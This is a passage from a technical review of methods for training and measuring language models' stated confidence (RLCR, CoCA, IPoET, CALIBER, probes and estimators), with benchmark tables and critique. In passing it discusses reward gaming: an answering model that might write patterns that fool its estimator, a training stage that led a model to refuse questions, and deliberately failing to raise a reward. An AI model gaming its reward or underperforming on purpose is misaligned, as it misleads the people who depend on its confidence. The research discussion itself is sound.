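The two classifiers differ only in their loss, but one scores answers badly on SimpleQA and acceptably on GSM8K, and the other does the opposite. Training on HotpotQA evidently did little to determine how they would score other kinds of questions. RLCR has the best average largely because it doesn't fail as badly on any dataset.

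The squared-error classifier may have learned mainly to check for supporting text, because most of its training questions lacked a relevant paragraph and the model usually got those wrong. Such a classifier would give low scores on tests that don't provide supporting text. Low scores would suit SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong, but would be severely underconfident on GSM8K, where most are right. The cross-entropy classifier must have learned something else, because its error on SimpleQA is mostly overconfidence.

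### Comparison with CoCA

Li and colleagues compare CoCA with two heads that read only the question, as CoCA's number does. One is a probe with two layers on the frozen hidden states of the RLVR model. The other, which they call an assessor, is a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three learned from maths problems. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are:

| Measure | Confidence | Maths | Code | Factual |
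|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | assessor | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| ECE | probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| | assessor | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| | CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The probe's large lead in AUROC on maths comes from AIME 2025, where it scored 1.00 and CoCA scored 0.40. The RLVR model solved only three problems on that test. Without AIME 2025, the probe averages 0.79 and CoCA averages 0.82. On the two larger sets, the probe is ahead on GSM8K (0.75 against 0.65) and slightly behind on Math500 (0.82 against 0.84).

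The probe is badly calibrated on code, with an ECE of 0.71, because it gave nearly all the programming problems a confidence close to 0, while the RLVR model solves about 77 percent of them. A few labeled examples would be enough to shift the scores to the right level. That wouldn't improve the AUROC of 0.62, so the probe would still be poor at identifying which problems the model fails.

The size of this failure varies between models. The probe's ECE on code was 0.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.27 for the smallest one and 0.23 for Llama3-8B. The difference in transfer is clearest in the Llama results. On maths, the probe, the assessor and CoCA were about equal, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78 and ECEs of 0.06 or 0.07. CoCA's AUROC was 0.75 on code and 0.74 on factual questions, while the probe and the assessor scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on these tasks.

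Outside maths, CoCA's confidence estimates are not always better than a probe's. On factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's probe has a lower ECE than CoCA and a better Brier score (0.21 against 0.24). The heads also don't change the model's answers, whereas CoCA's training slightly lowered this model's accuracy.

### An estimator that beats stated confidence

In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that reinforcement learning makes stated confidence better than a separate classifier. They suspect that the classifier was trained for too long in earlier comparisons.

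Their classifier, which they call an estimator, is a second model of about the same size as the one that answers. It reads the question and the full response, takes the hidden state h at the last token and computes

s = clip(w · h + b, 0, 1)

where clipping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Training minimises the squared error (s − c)² and adjusts the whole estimator, not just w and b.

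To test for overfitting, Xu and colleagues kept training an estimator on HotpotQA and tracked its Brier score. The score improved throughout on training examples, but on held-out HotpotQA questions it improved at first and then got worse. It worsened more on unfamiliar tests, rising from an early low of 0.184 to 0.258. They therefore chose a short training budget for the main experiments, which use RLCR's training data and two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last rows for each setting show their own method, IPoET, which also trains the answering model.

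| Model and training data | Confidence | AUROC | Brier score | AUROC, other tests | Brier score, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.596 | 0.244 | 0.646 | 0.204 | 0.171 |
| | RLVR + estimator | 0.757 | 0.195 | 0.724 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| | IPoET | 0.800 | 0.184 | 0.738 | 0.170 | 0.146 |
| Qwen, maths | RLCR | 0.625 | 0.184 | 0.600 | 0.282 | 0.272 |
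| | RLVR + estimator | 0.862 | 0.107 | 0.684 | 0.217 | 0.197 |
| | IPoET | 0.878 | 0.100 | 0.698 | 0.206 | 0.183 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.603 | 0.248 | 0.674 | 0.217 | 0.175 |
| | RLVR + estimator | 0.772 | 0.198 | 0.746 | 0.180 | 0.161 |
| | IPoET | 0.781 | 0.188 | 0.737 | 0.182 | 0.152 |
| Llama, maths | RLCR | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.616 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| | RLVR + estimator | 0.789 | 0.167 | 0.616 | 0.235 | 0.216 |
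| | IPoET | 0.824 | 0.152 | 0.622 | 0.226 | 0.191 |

On questions like those it was trained on, the estimator beats RLCR by a wide margin and has lower ECE in all four settings. On unfamiliar tests, the estimator usually ranks answers better, but RLCR has lower ECE in two of the four settings. With Llama trained on maths, RLCR also has the better Brier score, and the AUROCs are equal.

In these comparisons, the estimator scores the RLVR model's responses, while the RLCR model scores its own. Xu and colleagues removed this difference by also training an estimator on the RLCR model's responses. For Qwen trained on HotpotQA, the AUROC for the same answers rose from 0.596 with the stated number to 0.753 with the estimator. The responses therefore contained signs of error that the model's stated number didn't reflect. On the unfamiliar tests, the AUROC rose from 0.646 to 0.719, but calibration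 worsened, with ECE rising from 0.171 to 0.224.

The case against stated confidence is weaker than it looks from the table, because RLCR did unusually badly in these runs. Its Brier score of 0.244 on HotpotQA is worse than the 0.238 of a constant forecast. Damani and colleagues got a similarly poor AUROC of 0.58 from Qwen3-8B, but 0.69 from Qwen2.5-7B. On maths, Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.82 for RLCR on Qwen3-8B, and 0.86 when they first taught the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They used different test sets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.86 is about what the estimator achieves. Nobody has yet compared a carefully stopped estimator with stated confidence from a model given this preliminary training.

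The estimator's score also depends on its training budget. Its reported Brier score of 0.184 on unfamiliar tests is the lowest point on the curve from the overfitting experiment. Xu and colleagues justify the budget by the score on held-out HotpotQA questions and by the compute required, which is fair. But longer training could have produced a score of about 0.258, much worse than RLCR's 0.204.

The paper also concludes that a language model's internal representations contain richer confidence signals than its words. The experiments don't quite test that, because the hidden state h comes from the estimator, which receives the response as text, and not from the model that answered. The estimator's success shows that a well-trained model can find errors by reading the response, as a human expert might.

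### Training the answers and the estimator in turn

IPoET (Iterative Policy-Estimator Training) combines the two approaches. It starts with an RLVR model and an estimator trained on that model's responses. Then it alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the estimator and train the answering model with the reward c − (s − c)², plus a reward for the correct format.
2. Freeze the answering model, sample new responses from it, and train the estimator on them.

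The reward is the same as RLCR's, except that the estimator's score s replaces the stated confidence. The answering model never writes a confidence, so it can change s only by changing its response. As in RLCR, the expected reward for a response with probability p of being correct is highest when s = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains nothing by making a response look more likely to be correct than it is.

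The model gains by making strong and weak answers easier to tell apart. If a well-calibrated estimator gives 0.6 to every response, the average reward is 0.36. If it can give 0.9 to half of them and 0.3 to the other half, the average reward is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45, with no change in accuracy. The model might do this by showing the steps that matter, or through patterns of wording that the estimator recognises and a human reader wouldn't. Xu and colleagues don't examine the second possibility.

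IPoET improves on the fixed estimator's AUROC and Brier score in all four settings on familiar questions, though by much less than the estimator improves on RLCR. For Qwen on HotpotQA, a bootstrap test gave p-values of 0.0006 for AUROC and 0.03 for the Brier score. Training the answering model lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.087 to 0.055, but ECE rose to 0.107 after the estimator's update.

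Some of IPoET's gain could come from more training, so Xu and colleagues trained RLCR for as many steps. It didn't improve consistently, and after the longer maths training its accuracy on unfamiliar tests fell from 52.8 to 41.7 percent. This is good evidence that RLCR doesn't need more steps, but a longer RLVR run with a new estimator would be a more useful control because that method is IPoET's closest competitor.

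Alternating between training the answering model and training the estimator worked better than training both at once. On HotpotQA, IPoET, which alternates, reached an accuracy of 63.3 percent, up from 62.2 percent for the initial RLVR model. Simultaneous training lowered it to 60.5 percent, because the answering model gets its reward from an estimator that hasn't yet adapted to its responses. A third round of alternation brought almost no further improvement.

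IPoET is no slower than RLCR despite using a second model, because that model scores a finished response in one pass, whereas RLCR has to write its analysis token by token. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, IPoET took 500 seconds and RLCR took 555.

### Why heads transfer less well

Researchers usually train a head on a set of answers that they collect and mark once. Li and colleagues argue that these fixed labels teach the head surface signs of difficulty instead of the model's own uncertainty. In CoCA and RLCR, by contrast, the model improves as it learns to state its confidence, so the right confidence for a question may be 0.2 early in training and 0.7 later. Damani and colleagues suggest that these changes make the learning more robust.

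In the RLCR comparison, the classifiers learned from the same RLVR model that they later judged, so their labels weren't out of date. If frozen labels did harm, it must be because they covered too narrow a range of responses. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* offers some evidence for this, since it found an advantage in learning from responses throughout training. Xu and colleagues likewise found that updating the estimator on new responses helped most on unfamiliar tests, although the update also gave it more training.

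A classifier also overfits more easily when it has a limited set of labelled answers. In their RLCR run, Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 20,000 HotpotQA questions, so the model received rewards for up to 640,000 confidences, each for a new response. A large classifier that keeps training on a fixed set can memorise it, and the curves in Xu and colleagues' experiment suggest that this happened. Overfitting has the most direct support of the proposed explanations, and early stopping is a simple remedy.

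Damani and colleagues also suggest that a single model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. A separate classifier has to infer from the text what the answering model may already have represented. But the linear probe uses the answering model's own hidden states and did worse than the classifiers, so access to the representations isn't enough by itself. Access may help only when training can also change the representations, as it does in RLCR and with an adapter. An adapter trained on the same data as the probe and the classifiers would test this, but neither comparison includes one.

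RLCR might also transfer better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, which a head can't do. Xu and colleagues' results give this little support. Their estimators did worse on most measures when given RLCR responses, including the uncertainty analysis, than when given plain RLVR responses. The analysis may still help the model that writes it, even if it doesn't help a capable separate estimator.

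### Whether the score is the model's own

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an essay on whether language models have beliefs, describes reading beliefs from a model's internal state as a form of "mind-reading". That description fits a linear probe fairly well, but not a separate classifier, which is given only text that any reader could see. The classifier's score is a different model's assessment of the answer, even if the classifier started out as a copy of the answering model.

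Even a probe's score comes only partly from the model. The probe reads the model's hidden state, but its weights are learned from marked answers and may combine information that the model never combines itself. In Gemma, for example, Kumaran and colleagues found a readable signal that had no effect on the model's rating. On maths, the probe's score may also reflect general difficulty more than anything particular to the model, since the assessor did almost as well without the model's hidden states.

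If a probe gives an answer 0.2 and the model states 0.95, the gap does not show that the model knows the answer is wrong and hides it. Both numbers are uncertain estimates, and a probe that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate on a given answer. The model may also have the relevant information without using it when it writes a number, which is how Miao and Ungar interpret their results.

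A model has no access to its head's score unless a program puts the score into the prompt, so it can write "this is certainly correct" beside a confidence of 0.2. A head also can't explain its score, whereas a user can ask a model to explain a number it has stated, though the explanation may not give the real cause. But a head learns its scale from answers marked right or wrong, so it doesn't inherit the model's tendency to write 95 percent.

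### What access a head needs

Probes and adapters need the model's hidden states or weights, so anyone who runs an open model can build them, but only the provider can build them for a closed model. A text classifier needs only questions, responses and correctness labels, so a customer could train one for a closed model. If the provider hides the reasoning trace, however, the classifier has less evidence for judging the answer.

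Every head also depends on a particular version of the model. New weights can change the meaning of the values a probe reads. A text classifier will still run after an update, but its scores may be wrong if the new model makes different mistakes.

Users of closed models often have to rely on stated confidence because they can't add a head. Xu and colleagues tested stated confidence in GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 on HotpotQA, where IPoET scored 0.80, and from 0.56 to 0.69 on maths, where IPoET scored 0.88. But IPoET had trained on the same kinds of question, and each system judged its own answers, so the gap reflects differences in training and in the models' mistakes as well as in method. A fairer test would train a text classifier on marked answers from these commercial models and compare its scores with their stated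 confidence.

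## Confidence stated both before and after: CALIBER

Most results on confidence stated before and after the answer come from separate studies with different models, training data and test questions. Asking the same model for its confidence at both points, on the same questions, gives a more direct comparison. CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to write both numbers in one response.

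### Untrained models asked twice

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to state their confidence as a percentage before and after they answered, using 1,800 questions in each of three domains. The first prompt tells the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about its complexity, the number of steps and what might go wrong. The confidence stated after the answer comes from a second query.

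| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Average of five open models | factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
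| | logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| | maths | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Confidence stated after the answer is usually better than confidence stated before it, but mostly by a modest margin. The largest gain is in maths, where the average AUROC of the two commercial models rises from 0.61 to 0.77. Nearly all of this comes from Claude, whose confidence before answering is no better than chance in maths. GPT-5.4 and the open models gain only 0.03 there, though the open models gain slightly more on factual questions. The clearest exception is Claude on logic questions, where its confidence before answering ranks its answers better than its confidence afterwards.

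The calibration errors are high partly because Kale built the test sets so that neither right nor wrong answers could exceed 65 percent. A model that is right on 95 percent of ordinary questions, and states 95 percent confidence, would look badly overconfident on these sets. Always stating 50 percent would give an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than all but three of the ECEs in the table. The balancing doesn't distort AUROC in the same way, so AUROC is a better measure of how much seeing the answer improves the model's stated confidence.

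The pattern may not hold for coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. Another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt, with read-only access to the code, or afterwards, given the proposed patch. The earlier estimate had the higher AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.62 against 0.58), Claude Opus 4.5 (0.64 against 0.55) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.53 against 0.51).

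None of these differences is statistically significant, and most of the AUROCs are close to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the early estimate was 45 percent because the agent doubted it could find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw sensible code and estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT.

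Taking the lower of the two estimates cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.31, compared with using the later estimate alone. However, the models succeeded on only 22 to 35 percent of the tasks and were overconfident throughout, so almost any rule that lowered the estimates would have helped.

### Teaching the early estimate to predict the later one

For the open models, Kale also trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of each confidence prompt. The best probes beat the stated numbers in all three domains, by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. The probes trained after the answer were again better than those trained before it. Future confidence distillation tries to transfer some of that advantage to the earlier point:

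1. Train a probe on the hidden states after the answer to predict whether the answer is right.
2. Use this probe, the teacher, to give every training answer a score such as 0.83.
3. Train a linear predictor on the hidden states before the answer to reproduce the teacher's scores, minimising the squared error.

Only the last predictor runs when the system is in use, so it can give a confidence before the model has answered. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the five open models:

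| Domain | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, distillation closes between 53 and 72 percent of the gap. The paper reports different recovery figures (66 percent for factual questions, 59 for logic and 32 for maths), perhaps because it averages the percentages for each model.

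An early predictor can learn from a later one even though the early predictor never sees the answer. If the teacher is well calibrated, its average score over questions that look alike before the answer equals the share that the model gets right. The distilled predictor is therefore trained toward the same value as a probe trained directly on right and wrong marks, but its targets are less noisy. In the earlier example of a model with a 0.6 chance on every question, an ideal judge's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the marks. Distillation makes the before-answer estimate easier to learn, but it doesn't raise the limit on how good that estimate can be.

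This would also explain why the method needs few examples. With 25 training examples, the distilled predictors had an average ECE of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for direct probes. With 500, the figures were 0.19 and 0.23. The comparison is unfairly favorable to distillation, though, because the teacher was trained on the full training set of about a thousand marked answers. Someone with only 25 marked answers couldn't train such a teacher.

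The distilled predictors also outperformed direct probes on an unfamiliar dataset from the same domain, with an average ECE of 0.27 against 0.31 after 500 examples. When Kale tested them on a different domain, the advantage disappeared, and both kinds of predictor had ECEs between 0.55 and 0.64, far worse than always stating 50 percent.

### Two numbers in one response

CALIBER trains the model itself to write both estimates. Here is the format, with the numbers from one of the examples that Finlay and colleagues print:

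```
<pre_confidence> 0.80 </pre_confidence>
(reasoning trace, inside a pair of thinking tags)
<answer> 14 </answer>
<post_confidence> 0.30 </post_confidence>
```

In the question, one person catches flu and 196 people have it after two rounds of infection. The model must find how many people each person infects per round. The answer is 13, because (1 + 13)² = 196. The model instead wrote 1 + x + x² = 196, which leaves out the people that the first patient infects in the second round. This equation has no whole-number solution, a difficulty the model could not have foreseen from the question. When it discovered this, it guessed 14 and lowered its confidence.

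The before-answer number learns from the group target p̂, taken over 32 rollouts, and the after-answer number learns from the instance target c. The reward for a well-formatted response is

R = c + 1 + [1 − (p_before − p̂)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

where the second term is the reward for correct format. The algorithm applies the total to the whole response. Segmented credit assignment, which CoCA uses to keep the rewards for the confidence and the answer apart, would have made the comparison with other methods less controlled, so Finlay and colleagues left it out.

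### Why the early number needs a warm-up

Adding the rewards together nearly drowns out the one for the before-answer number. Suppose that a model solves a question 60 percent of the time and that two of its rollouts look like this:

| Before | Answer | After | Reward for the early number | Rewards for the answer and the late number | Total, without format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
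| 0.9 | right | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.99 | 2.90 |

The early forecast of 0.8 is closer to 0.6 and earns 0.05 more, but the rollout with the right answer earns 1.80 more from the other rewards, so the update reinforces the worse forecast. As in CoCA, a group whose early numbers are all the same provides no training signal for those numbers. When Finlay and colleagues trained with all the rewards from the start, the early numbers collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

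CALIBER's remedy is a warm-up stage that uses only the format reward and the reward for the before-answer number. This stage takes 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The researchers chose these lengths because the before-answer numbers covered a consistently wide range by then.

The warm-up doesn't reward right answers. CoCA's confidence-only epoch didn't either, and it led the model to refuse questions. That problem either didn't occur here or didn't last, since the 7B model's accuracy was 76.1 percent before training and 78.0 percent after. One possible reason is the larger group. In a group of 32, chance variation in p̂ only slightly lowers the reward for honest confidence, so failing on purpose would raise the reward less. The format reward may also help, because it requires an answer that the program can extract.

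### Comparison under one protocol

Finlay and colleagues trained every method on the same 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The models were Cohere's Command R7B and North Mini Code, which has 30 billion parameters. The suffix "-lite" marks a simplified version of a published method that keeps only its position and its target. For CALIBER, the scores are those of the after-answer number. These are the results on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source, BigMathDigits:

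| Size | Method | Position and target | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RLVR | no confidence training | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 78.9 |
| | RLCR | after, instance | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 78.6 |
| | COREA-lite | after, group | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 79.3 |
| | DCPO-lite | after, hybrid | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 78.9 |
| | CoCA-lite | before, group | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 80.1 |
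| | CALIBER | both, matched | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 78.0 |
| 30B | RLVR | no confidence training | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 | 83.3 |
| | RLCR | after, instance | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 82.6 |
| | COREA-lite | after, group | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 | 82.7 |
| | DCPO-lite | after, hybrid | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 | 81.7 |
| | CoCA-lite | before, group | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 | 82.8 |
| | CALIBER | both, matched | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 | 81.7 |

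At 7B, CALIBER has less than half the ECE of DCPO-lite, the best of the methods that state one number. Its lead over the closest competitor is much smaller on the other measures, at 0.006 in Brier score and 0.013 in AUROC. At 30B, CALIBER has no clear lead, and RLCR has the best Brier score. The differences in ECE among the leading methods are too small to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 by chance with about 3,000 responses.

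Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on the same BigMathDigits problems used for the table, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. At 7B, this probably helped CALIBER less than the other methods. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the other methods had five to choose from, but CALIBER had only one saved after training began on its after-answer number.

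The 30B version of CoCA-lite is the model from the first section that writes nearly the same number for every question, so its confidence is almost uninformative despite the low ECE. This isn't evidence against stating confidence first, because CoCA-lite lacks segmented credit assignment and a warm-up. It therefore has no protection against the collapse that CALIBER's warm-up is meant to prevent. The full CoCA discriminated well on maths in Li and colleagues' experiments. Even CoCA-lite has an AUROC of 0.681 at 7B, although every other method that trains the confidence does better.

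### Results outside mathematics

Finlay and colleagues then tested the same checkpoints on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA without further selection, so these results are a cleaner comparison.

| Size | Method | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RLCR | 0.149 | 0.601 | 0.161 | 0.814 | 0.546 | 0.655 |
| | COREA-lite | 0.218 | 0.622 | 0.121 | 0.840 | 0.464 | 0.657 |
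| | DCPO-lite | 0.127 | 0.599 | 0.141 | 0.789 | 0.540 | 0.669 |
| | CoCA-lite | 0.387 | 0.553 | 0.130 | 0.606 | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| | CALIBER | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.130 | 0.618 | 0.144 | 0.808 | 0.437 | 0.670 |
| | COREA-lite | 0.090 | 0.733 | 0.183 | 0.868 | 0.492 | 0.683 |
| | DCPO-lite | 0.100 | 0.697 | 0.119 | 0.839 | 0.374 | 0.599 |
| | CoCA-lite | 0.190 | 0.571 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.756 | 0.487 |
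| | CALIBER | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE in five of the six comparisons, but it never has the highest AUROC outright. Its advantage is more in how closely its stated confidence matches accuracy than in how well that confidence ranks the answers. COREA-lite, which trains the confidence stated after the answer on the supposedly wrong target, has the highest AUROC in five of the six.

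An ECE that is good relative to other methods can still be poor in absolute terms. On SimpleQA, the 7B model is right 5 percent of the time but states an average confidence of about 35 percent. Its Brier score is 0.163, worse than the 0.048 it would get by always stating 5 percent. On GPQA, its score of 0.246 is also slightly worse than the 0.236 it would get by always stating its accuracy on that dataset. The 30B model does better than this constant forecast on GPQA, with 0.205 against 0.244, and both models beat it by a wide margin on TriviaQA.

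### Matching the target to the position

Finlay and colleagues attribute CALIBER's results to the match between each number's position and its target. To test this, they trained a version with the targets swapped, so the before-answer number learned from the instance target and the after-answer number from the group target. The scores are again for the after-answer number.

| Test | 7B ECE, swapped | 7B ECE, matched | 7B AUROC, swapped | 7B AUROC, matched | 30B ECE, swapped | 30B ECE, matched | 30B AUROC, swapped | 30B AUROC, matched |
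|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.806 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.800 | 0.809 | 0.256 | 0.111 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.536 | 0.399 | 0.698 | 0.673 |

On familiar maths problems at 7B, the swap makes little difference, and the swapped version has slightly better ECE, Brier score and accuracy. Its low ECE suggests that CALIBER's large lead over the single-number methods on these problems comes from something both versions share, such as training in stages or writing two numbers. Outside maths, the matched version has the lower ECE in all six comparisons, which is the paper's best evidence for matching.

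The larger gaps at 30B are harder to interpret because the training schedules differ. At that size, CALIBER's first stage lasted 100 steps, followed by 400 steps with the full set of rewards. The swapped run's first stage apparently lasted 400 steps at both sizes, which left 100 steps with the full set at 30B. At 7B the stage lengths are equal, but the swapped run's first stage also rewarded right answers.

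Comparing RLCR with COREA-lite is a simpler check, because both state one number after the answer and differ only in the target. If matching mattered greatly, RLCR should do better. Across the four tests and two model sizes, each has the lower ECE in four of the eight comparisons, and COREA-lite has the higher AUROC in seven.

The theory does predict a cost for the group target in this position, but the cost can be small. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for it. For an answer with a chance p_h of being right, on a question the model solves with probability p_x, the target is off on average by

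(1 − α)(p_x − p_h)

Here α is the weight the target gives to the answer's own correctness. It is 1 for the instance target and 1/32 for the group target with 32 rollouts. The error disappears when p_h equals p_x, as it does on questions the model always or never solves. If most questions are close to one of these extremes, the group target loses little information about the answer and is much less noisy on the other questions. COREA-lite's results fit this explanation.

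The other half of the claim, that the before-answer number needs the group target, remains untested. No single-number run trains the before-answer number on the instance target, and the experiment with swapped targets doesn't score that number. In theory, both targets lead to the same before-answer forecast, so any benefit from the group target should come from less noise.

### How far the numbers move

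With two numbers, one can see how much the model changes its estimate after working on the question. Finlay and colleagues report that outside maths, the 7B model's confidence rises by 4.97 percentage points on average when the answer is right and falls by 3.61 points when it is wrong. The averages for each test are more varied:

| Test | Answer | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
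| BigMathDigits | right | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| | wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| GPQA | right | 0.528 | 0.466 | 0.890 | 0.648 |
| | wrong | 0.510 | 0.408 | 0.888 | 0.504 |
| TriviaQA | right | 0.641 | 0.813 | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| | wrong | 0.514 | 0.540 | 0.885 | 0.525 |
| SimpleQA | right | 0.429 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.534 |
| | wrong | 0.372 | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.443 |

On maths, the 7B model's stated confidence before answering is 0.16 higher on average for questions it goes on to get right than for those it gets wrong. The gap grows to 0.29 after the answer, so more than half of it is there before the model starts work. On GPQA, the early gap is only 0.02. Recalling an answer can raise confidence sharply, as in a TriviaQA question about whose secretary Della Street was. The model's confidence was 0.2 before it answered Perry Mason and 0.9 afterwards.

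Whether confidence rises or falls after the model answers is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, the 7B model's confidence rises on average even when the answer is wrong, and on GPQA it falls even when the answer is right. On every test, confidence rises more or falls less for right answers than for wrong ones, but a user would have to know the usual change for that kind of question to interpret it.

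At 30B, the confidence stated before the answer barely varies between questions anymore. It averages between 0.88 and 0.94 in every row, including on SimpleQA, where the model is right 5 percent of the time. On BigMathDigits, the 30B model's confidence falls by about 10 points on average after it answers. The confidence stated after the answer is well calibrated there, so the confidence stated before it must be about 10 points too high.

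The warm-up may only have postponed the collapse. In the second stage, which lasted 400 steps at 30B but only 100 at 7B, the reward for the early number again competes with much more variable rewards. Early numbers recorded throughout training would show whether their range narrowed during this stage. Segmented credit assignment, which Finlay and colleagues suggest for future work, might prevent the collapse.

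The 30B results also weaken one explanation for CALIBER's good calibration on unfamiliar questions. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early number gives the model an explicit estimate of how hard a question is, which it can adjust when it states the later number. The 7B model fits this account, because its early number averages about 0.75 on BigMathDigits, 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.52 on GPQA and 0.37 on SimpleQA, which ranks the tests in the same order as its accuracy does. But the 30B model achieved its ECE of 0.025 on GPQA with an early number that barely changes between tests.

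The warm-up itself could be responsible if it taught the model to use a wider range of values, as CalibSFT does. Repeating the same warm-up and then training on the after-answer number alone would test whether the before-answer number has to stay in the response.

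## What each placement costs and which decisions it can serve

Confidence stated before the answer is usually the weaker estimate, but it is available before the model generates any of the answer. How useful that is depends on whether the main constraint is time, tokens or setup. A late score delays any decision that relies on it. Producing the score may also take extra tokens, and it may require training or access to the model's internals.

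### Tokens until the score arrives

Li and colleagues compared CoCA with RLCR and majority voting, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and training on maths. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times, and the confidence is the share of those answers that match the most common one. The token counts cover everything the model writes before the confidence score is available.

| Domain | Method | Tokens until the score | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
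|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | CoCA | 10 | 0.73 | 49.9 |
| | RLCR | 840 | 0.85 | 49.0 |
| | majority voting | 9,549 | 0.80 | 54.4 |
| Code | CoCA | 10 | 0.74 | 77.5 |
| | RLCR | 209 | 0.67 | 74.5 |
| | majority voting | 1,996 | 0.69 | 79.3 |
| Factual | CoCA | 10 | 0.70 | 29.0 |
| | RLCR | 122 | 0.67 | 25.2 |
| | majority voting | 1,685 | 0.75 | 32.9 |

Li and colleagues describe the AUROCs as broadly comparable. The maths scores look less so, but most of the gap between CoCA and RLCR comes from the two small AIME sets. Both methods score 0.66 on GSM8K, and on Math500 CoCA scores 0.86 and RLCR 0.91. CoCA's leads in coding and factual questions also each come from one test set, MBPP (0.73 against 0.59) and TriviaQA (0.73 against 0.66). It is 0.01 behind on HumanEval and SimpleQA.

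Neither placement is better overall, but the difference can be large on a particular task. On GSM8K, which has over 1,300 problems, majority voting clearly beats CoCA, scoring 0.78 against 0.66. Its extra tokens also raise answer accuracy by two to four points over CoCA.

Most of RLCR's 840 tokens are reasoning and the answer, which a CoCA model also has to write if the user wants an answer. The confidence score is equally short before or after the answer, although an uncertainty analysis can more than double the length of a short response. A score given before the answer therefore saves the answer's tokens only if the system uses it to stop the response or send the question elsewhere.

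### Sending questions to a stronger model

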